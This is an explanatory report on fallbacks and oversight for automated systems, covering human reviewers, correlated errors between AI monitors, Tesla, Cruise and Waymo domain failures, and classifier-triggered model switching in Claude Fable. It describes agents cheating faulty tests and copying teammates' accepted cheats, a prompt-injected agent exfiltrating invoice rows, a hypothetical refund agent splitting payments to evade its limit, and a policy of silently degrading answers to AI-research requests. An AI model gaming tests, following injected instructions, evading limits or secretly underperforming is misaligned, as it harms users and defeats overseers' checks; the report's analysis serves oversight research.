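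For one group of 44 participants, a model screened the actions first. It flagged all seven that went beyond the task, along with three that the task required. Participants still approved the seven unauthorized actions 46% of the time.

A second group reviewed all 18 actions and blocked 60% of the unauthorized ones. A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and blocked only about 40%. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved two-thirds of the unauthorized actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

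Some of these approvals may reflect what people wanted. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The task hadn't requested the call, but many travelers would welcome it. Only 35% let the assistant read private messages. The participants also had no real money or data at stake.

Reviewers may also approve a harmful action because the request leaves out facts they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the full invoice rows into a file. It then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing where the file's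 contents came from.

The team showed 80 volunteers requests like this one, half of them unsafe, in four formats.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The action, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
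| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain, because the estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even in the best format, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

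Careful review also takes time that users may not be willing to spend. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests would take almost two hours. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents caused with users' files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval. Because the reports cover only things that went wrong, they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

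According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when necessary review its approval requests less closely. Only 20% of the developers in the study logged or audited what their agents did, so the others may find it hard to trace a mistake afterward.

Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last.

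The agents' code may have improved during those months, which would justify more approvals, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They consider habituation more likely, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

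### Testing the reviewers

A bank can measure its reviewers' attention directly by inserting test proposals that contain errors, as Hsu and colleagues propose. The system blocks each test proposal from taking effect, even if a reviewer approves it. The bank can also record how long reviewers spend on each decision and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

Hsu and colleagues would test the whole handover for an agent that asks for help only when it needs it. They would measure whether the agent asks at the right moment and how long an employee takes to acknowledge the request and to gain competent control. They would also check what information the employee receives, whether the unfinished work is intact, and what the agent does while it waits.

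Inserting a small number of errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. Suppose an employee reviews 1,000 proposals a week, and the bank adds 20 wrong ones. If the employee catches 19, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is about 75% to 99.9%. The bank would need several weeks of tests to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

The tests may also change the behavior they measure. If only 1 in 1,000 real proposals is wrong, the 20 test cases make errors about twenty times as common, and the employee may become more alert. That is useful if the tests are permanent, but a one-week trial would overstate how well the employee performs in an ordinary week. Bainbridge raised the related objection that operators will stop trusting a computer if designers artificially increase its failures to keep them awake. The bank could reduce this risk by telling employees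 after each test that the error was deliberate.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual real cases. They also want safeguards against employers using the results to punish staff. The choice of test cases matters too, because an employee who catches every $5,000 refund may still miss an unrecognized $40 charge.

### Second models that make the same mistakes

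Using a second model as the fallback avoids the problem of human boredom, and a bank can run thousands of copies at once. But the second model can take over safely only if it is right where the first is wrong, and different models often fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

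Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A developer who replaces both the main model and the fallback with more accurate ones may therefore get fewer errors overall, but the two models may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

Suppose the bank's two models are each wrong on 10% of messages, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever they disagree. The monitor misses an error when both models give the same wrong answer. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of messages, and if each chose among three wrong answers at random, they would give the same wrong answer on 0.33%. If the second model is instead wrong on half of the messages that the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 5%. If they give the same answer on 60% of those,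 the monitor misses errors on 3% of all messages.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse because weaker models that made the same mistakes outvoted the best one.

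*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had answered incorrectly, and found that in some cases the models agreed because the question or its official answer was flawed. The overlap in models' errors also depends on the task, so the bank would have to measure, on its own messages, how often the second model is right on the cases that the first one gets wrong or hands over.

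### Models that copy another agent's cheating

A second model may also learn a bad solution from the agent it replaces. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents had to solve programming problems. One of the tests used to check their code was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited code that targeted specific tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the incorrect answer the test required.

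Agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then put agents built on the same model into teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests two reasons agents copy the cheat: the "accepted" label may act as permission, and the record shows them a method that works. A teammate's warning about the faulty test reduced cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but 82% of agents still cheated when the record had already marked it as accepted.

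The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the results don't show how often such copying starts or spreads in other work.

These agents were teammates rather than fallbacks, but a fallback model often reads the same kind of record. Suppose the refund agent evades its $200 limit by splitting a payment between two case numbers, and the log lists both payments as accepted. A second model that takes over the customer's next claim could treat the log as an example to follow. This is another reason to enforce the limit in the payment tool, where neither model can change it.

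### What the second model inherits, and what it loses

Developers can give the second model the whole conversation, a summary or only the unfinished work. Vaid compared the first two. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A short summary therefore seems to pass on much less of the bad example, but the experiment did not measure how much useful information the notes left out.

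Other experiments show that a capable fallback can fail when the handover omits the rules or the relevant facts. Permission checkers that had the rules caught far more forbidden job cancellations once they also had information about who owned each job. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests once they had access to the user's original restriction and the log.

A summary doesn't necessarily remove an attacker's influence either. In the invoice example, a second model might receive only `report.csv` and an instruction to send it. It would complete the attack by sending the file, even though it never saw the supplier's hidden text.

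Hossain and colleagues address this with software that records where each file came from. If an agent reads k sources and then writes a file, the record follows the rule

origins(new file) ⊇ origins(source 1) ∪ … ∪ origins(source k)

A new file inherits the origins of everything the agent read to produce it, including sources the agent copied nothing from. Before a risky action, the software compares this history with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". In a separate test, it detected 89% of 120 violations. When it also blocked actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%.

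The refund agent's handover could follow the same principle. The second model should receive the bank's rules, the reason for the alarm and the customer's original message, marked as untrusted text. It should get the list of completed payments from the bank's ledger instead of the first agent's account, so that it doesn't repeat a refund the first agent failed to report.

### Cascades and routers

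Developers also hand cases from one model to another to save money. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a stronger one takes over if the cheap model's confidence is low. A router chooses a model before either answers. Some AI companies also use routers for safety, sending risky requests to a different model.

If the cheap model costs c₁ per message, the stronger one costs c₂, and the cheap model hands over a share h of messages, then

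average cost of a cascade = c₁ + h × c₂

At prices of 1 cent and 10 cents, a cascade that hands over 20% of messages costs 3 cents per message. A router saves the cost of the cheap model's discarded answers but adds the cost of the routing decision, r:

average cost of a router = r + (1 − h) × c₁ + h × c₂

With r at 0.1 cents, this comes to 2.9 cents. Sending everything to the stronger model would cost 10.

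The savings don't measure accuracy, which depends on which cases the cheap model hands over. Suppose the cheap model is right on 80 of 100 messages and hands over the 20 it is least sure about, including 12 it got wrong. The stronger model answers 17 of those 20 correctly, so the cascade is right on 89 messages. Of the 11 errors, 8 are on messages the cheap model did not hand over. Making the stronger model perfect would fix only the other 3, so the bank would gain more from a better confidence score.

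In the Colombian law test, which used real models, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. That is the upper limit for a router choosing among them, and it is 7.9 percentage points above the best single model's score. No router that always reaches this limit exists, because it would have to know which answer was right. A simple majority vote did worse than using the best model for every question.

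A cascade is also an incomplete fallback for domain exits. The first model hands over cases where its confidence is low, but its confidence can be high on a request outside the domain. For example, the refund agent might have high confidence on a request for a poem. If it does pass the request on, the stronger model will probably write a better poem, which is still outside the domain. The second model needs its own scope statement, and some cases have to go to a person or be refused.

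### What laboratory handovers leave out

Laboratory studies make failures far more common than they usually are in practice. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day went beyond the task, and half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe. The sessions were also short, at about 11 and 20 minutes, whereas Bainbridge expected attention to fail after half an hour. In 92 of the 129 driving studies, each participant experienced more than one condition, which gave many of them practice that an ordinary driver wouldn't have. Crashes on real roads have involved drivers who had stopped paying attention long before they needed to act.

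Yu and colleagues' record of code reviews covers seven months of real work, but it doesn't show which approvals were mistakes. In the laboratory studies, researchers know the right answers, but the studies are too short for boredom to set in. Inserting test cases with known answers into ordinary work could combine both advantages, if employers continue the tests for months.

Studies of the errors that models share use complete, self-contained questions, but a second model used as a fallback may have to take over a half-finished task, with an angry customer and a payment in progress. The experiments also don't overload the fallback, as a wave of fraud could.

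## The road record: domain limits and fallbacks in automated driving

Crash investigators see failures that no experimenter planned, in systems that companies had already judged ready for the public. A different part of the design failed in each of three US cases. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot outside its stated domain, a Cruise robotaxi's fallback maneuver injured a pedestrian, and Waymo's robotaxis sent more requests for human help during a power outage than the company could handle.

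### Tesla Autopilot: a stated domain that the car did not enforce

Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, so it is a level 2 system. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla's manual described the steering feature as meant for limited-access highways, which have no crossing traffic, but the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

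The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but it can't compel carmakers to follow them. In its report on the Florida crash, the NTSB named the operational design domains of level 2 systems as a safety issue. Its chairman said that "system safeguards were lacking" (Fortune, 2017). The board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. According to IndustryWeek, the other five described what they were doing, but Tesla never officially responded. The board's chair repeated the request in a letter in October 2021, four years later (PBS, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*, 2021).

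According to All Global News' *NTSB Chair Urges Elon Musk to Redesign Tesla Autopilot*, Tesla's position was that domain limits don't apply to level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them. The driver of a level 2 car is both the monitor and the fallback, so the arrangement works only if the driver pays attention and knows the limits. The crash record suggests that many drivers did not.

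The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, reviewed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 of them, for example because the data were insufficient or the other driver was at fault. It sorts the remaining 467 into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
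- In 145, the car left the road in low-traction conditions, such as on wet pavement.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering feature by accident.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged more confidence than its weak controls on use justified. Tesla's recommendations excluded low-traction conditions, so the 145 low-traction crashes include the clearest cases of Autopilot operating outside its domain. The 211 frontal crashes are mainly evidence that human monitoring failed, and some may have happened on roads where Autopilot was meant to work. Enforcing the domain would therefore have prevented only some of the 467 crashes.

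In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* describes planned changes: more prominent alerts, suspension from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention, and additional checks when drivers use it outside controlled-access highways. The last change implies that the software could distinguish these highways from other roads, but Tesla used that information to check on the driver instead of preventing Autosteer from engaging. General Motors' Super Cruise, also a level 2 system, works only on roads the company has mapped, so a stricter limit was technically possible.

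NHTSA began to question the remedy four months later. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In the agency's tests, warnings to inattentive drivers began at about the same point as before, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 98.8% of the recalled cars had the remedy by the end of 2025. That figure doesn't measure whether drivers stopped using Autopilot where it wasn't designed to work.

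### Cruise: a fallback that made the injury worse

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise explained in its recall report to NHTSA that November that the software had classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so it tried to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the car had also failed to keep track of the pedestrian, although one of its cameras showed her legs. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

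Pulling over is often a better minimal risk condition than stopping in a lane, but the choice depends on knowing the current state. The safety proof for run-time assurance also assumes that this state is known. The Cruise car had already reached a stable stop, but its fallback then moved it because its assessment of the collision was wrong.

The rule for when a classifier should decline to answer suggests how low the chance that someone was under the car should have been before it moved. Suppose a blocked lane costs $500 and dragging a person costs $10 million. Moving is then worthwhile only if that chance is below 500 / 10,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. A system that has just lost track of a pedestrian can't establish that the chance is that low.

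Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so they would stay stopped in such a case. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had not yet driven that far without a person at the wheel, so ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the fault beforehand. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

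### Waymo: hundreds of cars asking for help at once

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so the outage alone did not put them outside their operational design domain. But in some cases a car requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for it before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had adopted these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

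Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that the first signals failed at about noon and that its cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed down. At 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and began to park its cars or recall them to depots. It had already started recalling some at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power, so the outage both created the demand for help and disrupted the company's operations.

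Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition, under which a car "cannot proceed" without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with cars, but its count of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

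At least three of the cars also hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, according to SFCTA. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and waited up to 53 minutes. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, noted that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. A system that treats each car as independent isn't designed to handle that ordering.

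Such a fallback can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose ten remote employees each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes. Waymo declined to tell the city its ratio of remote operators to cars, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the outage was a failure of operational management rather than of software.

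Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should let it react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which makes the monitor less cautious there, so cars send fewer requests for help. This does little harm if most of the requests were unnecessary, but the cars will also cross some intersections where a remote employee might have told them to wait.

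### Floods and closed freeway lanes in 2026

A company can also respond to a failure by narrowing the domain. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit but only slowed down, and it drove into the flooded section. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. A permanent fix was still in development.

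Such limits depend on forecasts and maps, which are less precise than a view of the road. In November 2026, Waymo tracked a storm in advance, reduced its San Francisco fleet and then paused the service. Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection and another became disabled, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

Freeway construction has been harder to handle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 times that Waymo cars entered construction zones in April and May, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs marking the ramps as closed. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones because they failed to recognize the zone or prioritized avoiding other hazards. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and resumed on June 25.

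Despite the fix, three more cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no collision occurred. It then paused freeway rides in its other markets, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo later issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for the closed lanes and one for cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

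Waymo could remove all freeways from the domain at once, because its cars can identify which roads are freeways. To exclude only the closed lanes, the cars would have to recognize a temporary boundary from cones and signs, or someone would have to supply its location. Removing all freeways is more reliable but rules out many useful trips. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that expansion to 15 cities keeps producing situations the cars are not prepared for, so this choice will keep coming up as the service grows.

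### Crash rates inside the domain

These failures need to be weighed against a large amount of ordinary driving. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The committee also says that companies testing or running autonomous vehicles reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in 12 months. That count alone is weak evidence about safety, because it doesn't show how far the cars drove, how severe the crashes were or how often human drivers crash on the same roads.

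Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, made such a comparison in a study covering 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA, whoever was at fault, and estimated the human rate from police records in the same areas. They left out freeways, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and allowed for injuries that nobody reports to the police. The measure is

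reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per mile / human crashes per mile)

Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* quotes a later company figure of 91% for serious injuries. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Liability claims depend on who was responsible, so the two methods have different weaknesses. Their agreement makes a large safety benefit on city streets likely.

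However, the evidence doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo's domain was growing and its worst problems of 2026 occurred. It establishes little about deaths, because they are too rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The comparison also leaves out harm without a collision, such as the ambulance's 40-minute delay.

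A low average crash rate can also hide a specific fault inside the domain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped correctly for a school bus but then started moving again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

### How the rules treat a domain exit

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on highways, contains unusually exact rules for the handover. When the system knows in advance that it can't continue, for example because its permitted stretch of road is about to end, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it could still stop by itself before that point. If the driver doesn't respond, the stopping maneuver normally begins no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, and it should brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the highest speed that the regulation allows, the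 request must therefore come at least

36.1 × 10 + 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 524 meters

before the end of the domain. The system can meet this requirement for an exit that appears on its map, but not for a sudden one such as a flooded lane.

A broader draft UN regulation covers automated driving systems in general. A UN working party agreed on it in January 2026 and sent it for a vote planned for June. The draft requires the system to detect the limits of its domain and to reach a minimal risk condition when it can't continue and no user takes over. Since one set of numbers can't suit every kind of vehicle, the draft relies heavily on a safety case, the manufacturer's structured argument that the system is safe, together with tests and monitoring in service.

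In California, the domain is part of a company's permit. Since 2018 the state has required manufacturers to certify that a driverless car can't operate autonomously outside its disclosed domain, a kind of restriction that Autopilot lacked. The DMV imposed the November freeway ban by changing Waymo's permit. A company that expands its domain may also have to update its passenger safety plan, and CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved such an update in August. In its January filing, Waymo had opposed a new public disclosure for each domain change, arguing that the DMV already publishes a description.

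California tightened its rules in April 2026, as the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. Local emergency officials can now declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter, and cars already inside must leave, according to Sierra Daily News. The boundary of the domain can therefore change during a trip, and the car receives the change in a message instead of detecting it with its sensors. The car doesn't have to recognize an emergency from the street, but this approach depends on quick communication, which was poor during the outage. A car waiting for a remote employee may also be unable to leave when the order arrives.

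### What incident records leave out

Most public records begin with a crash or a complaint. A driver who uses Autopilot on an unsuitable road and gets home safely normally leaves no trace in them. The chance that a domain exit causes harm is

harmful exits / all exits

and these records supply at best the top number. For example, the 145 Autopilot crashes in low traction would suggest a high risk if they came from a million such trips, and a risk one hundred times lower if they came from 100 million. Nor do the records show how many exits a monitor caught in time.

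Some records include events that caused no harm. California requires companies that test autonomous cars to report when a safety driver takes control, and California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covers more than 9 million test miles in a year. But a safety driver may take over for many reasons, and driverless services have no such driver. The state's count of two-minute stops covers those services, but someone has to review each case to tell a car that needed help from one stuck in traffic. In simulator studies, the experimenters know how many times they asked drivers to take over.

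Companies also control much of the information. Tesla redacted parts of its report on a fatal crash in Missouri in which driver assistance was on (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*). Cruise admitted in 2024 to submitting a false report to NHTSA that left out the dragging. Waymo at first treated its number of stops during the outage as confidential, then released it three weeks later.

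Regulators could ask companies to report every exit that a car detects, harmful or not. That would supply much of the missing denominator, but the total would omit every exit that the car's own monitor missed. For example, the cars that drove between the cones because they didn't recognize a construction zone would not have reported leaving their domain.

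## The record of commercial AI models that hand requests to another model

Companies also hand requests from one language model to another in products the public uses. The largest case is probably Claude Fable, a line of models that Anthropic has offered since June 2026. When an automated check flags a request to Fable as possibly dangerous, a less capable Claude model usually answers it. OpenAI had already done something similar with its coding agent. Both companies wanted to prevent people from misusing the model, rather than prevent the model's own errors, and this changes what the fallback has to do.

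### The path of a request to Fable

Fable's monitor is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. If a user asks for a summary of a long report, a passage she has never seen can therefore trigger the fallback.

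If a classifier flags a request, the system normally runs it again on one of Anthropic's Opus models. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. Users can turn off this switching between models, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation.

The fallback depends on the subject. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also have fallbacks (Anthropic, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*), so the models form a chain.

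| Subject of the flagged request | Fable models | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology that could also serve a weapon | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Building frontier language models | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

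Opus 5 can take over biology requests because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable at long research tasks. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so it needed a fallback too. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, and a request sent to it can still be refused.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the two-stage monitor on Opus 5. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the text itself.

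The switch is latched, like the ground-avoidance maneuver in the F-16. In the Claude apps, Opus handles the conversation until the user switches back. The classifiers may then flag it again because the conversation still contains the original request.

Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface (API) have to set up the switch themselves. Until they do, a flagged request returns a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they can name up to three fallback models or accept the one that Anthropic recommends for each category. If the fallback model is overloaded, the system returns the refusal. Developers therefore need enough capacity on the fallback model for the number of refusals they expect, just as Waymo needed enough remote staff during the power outage.

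A classifier can also stop Fable in the middle of an answer. If the answer is being streamed to the user, the fallback model continues from the partial text but doesn't receive any tool requests Fable made in that answer. If the bank's refund agent ran on Fable, the fallback might therefore repeat a refund, unless the bank held payments until the answer was complete.

### Why the fallback is a weaker model

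In run-time assurance, a more trustworthy component replaces the main one because the main one may fail. A misuse fallback replaces a component that may be working properly, because a correct answer could help someone build a weapon. The replacement must be less able to help with the dangerous part of a task while remaining useful to everyone else, but it doesn't have to be more reliable.

Chow's rule for when a classifier should decline to answer can be adapted to this case. Let p be the probability that a request is malicious. H is the harm a malicious user could do with each model's answer, and V is the answer's value to a legitimate user:

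fall back if p × (H_strong − H_weak) > (1 − p) × (V_strong − V_weak)

Suppose the weaker answer costs a legitimate user $1 in lost value and the stronger one would let a malicious user do $1 million more damage. The system should fall back whenever p, the probability that the user is malicious, is above about 1 in a million. The policy would be worthwhile even if almost every request it diverted were harmless. However, if a malicious user could get the same help elsewhere, the fallback would prevent almost no harm.

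Anthropic's written scope for the cybersecurity classifiers follows similar reasoning. In July 2026, Anthropic published four classes of request:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
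| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow |

The list works like the "exclude" rows of a domain table, but the monitor can't measure the most important condition in the second row. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful cases there differ in who is doing the work and under what authority. A hired security tester and a burglar may send the same words, and Wan and colleagues' proof about situations that look identical to a monitor implies that even a better text classifier can't tell them apart.

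Both companies therefore also check identity. Anthropic has verification programs through which security teams and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards. These programs add information that the request doesn't contain, much as the stated rules did for the permission checkers of coding agents.

For everyone else, Anthropic uses what it calls a safety margin, in which the classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin was much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Many of Fable's false alarms therefore result from the chosen threshold rather than a malfunction.

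### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, which is the same model with some safeguards lifted for approved organizations. At launch, flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to Opus 4.8, as did suspected attempts at distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable's answers. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

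Fable treated requests about developing frontier language models differently. Its system card, a long technical document that accompanies a model, disclosed that Fable would limit its effectiveness on these requests without notifying the user. After an outcry, Anthropic reversed the policy within two days (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Flagged requests of this kind would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason.

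Anthropic defended the original policy by arguing that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests, which let Anthropic launch sooner with "very few false positives". The company still called the decision "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

Hiding a safeguard keeps attackers from learning from visible blocks, but it also removes the main way to discover false alarms. A researcher who gets a poor answer about her training code can't tell whether the problem was too hard for Fable or a classifier had flagged her request. She has no reason to report an error or try another model, and she may abandon a good idea because the answer made it look bad. Outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claim about false positives, because the affected users didn't know they had been affected.

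### False alarms after the launch

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Fable returned on July 1 with an additional classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

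For biology users, by contrast, fallbacks became less frequent a month later. Anthropic had launched Fable with almost all biology requests blocked rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts to review them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update, which took effect on August 6, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

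For every 1,000 biology requests that the old classifier diverted, the new one would therefore divert about 150. The other 850 are mostly requests that Anthropic now considers safe, such as questions about symptoms or lab results, but they also include any dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it does not give a miss rate in its announcement. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback model, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional drug development without special access.

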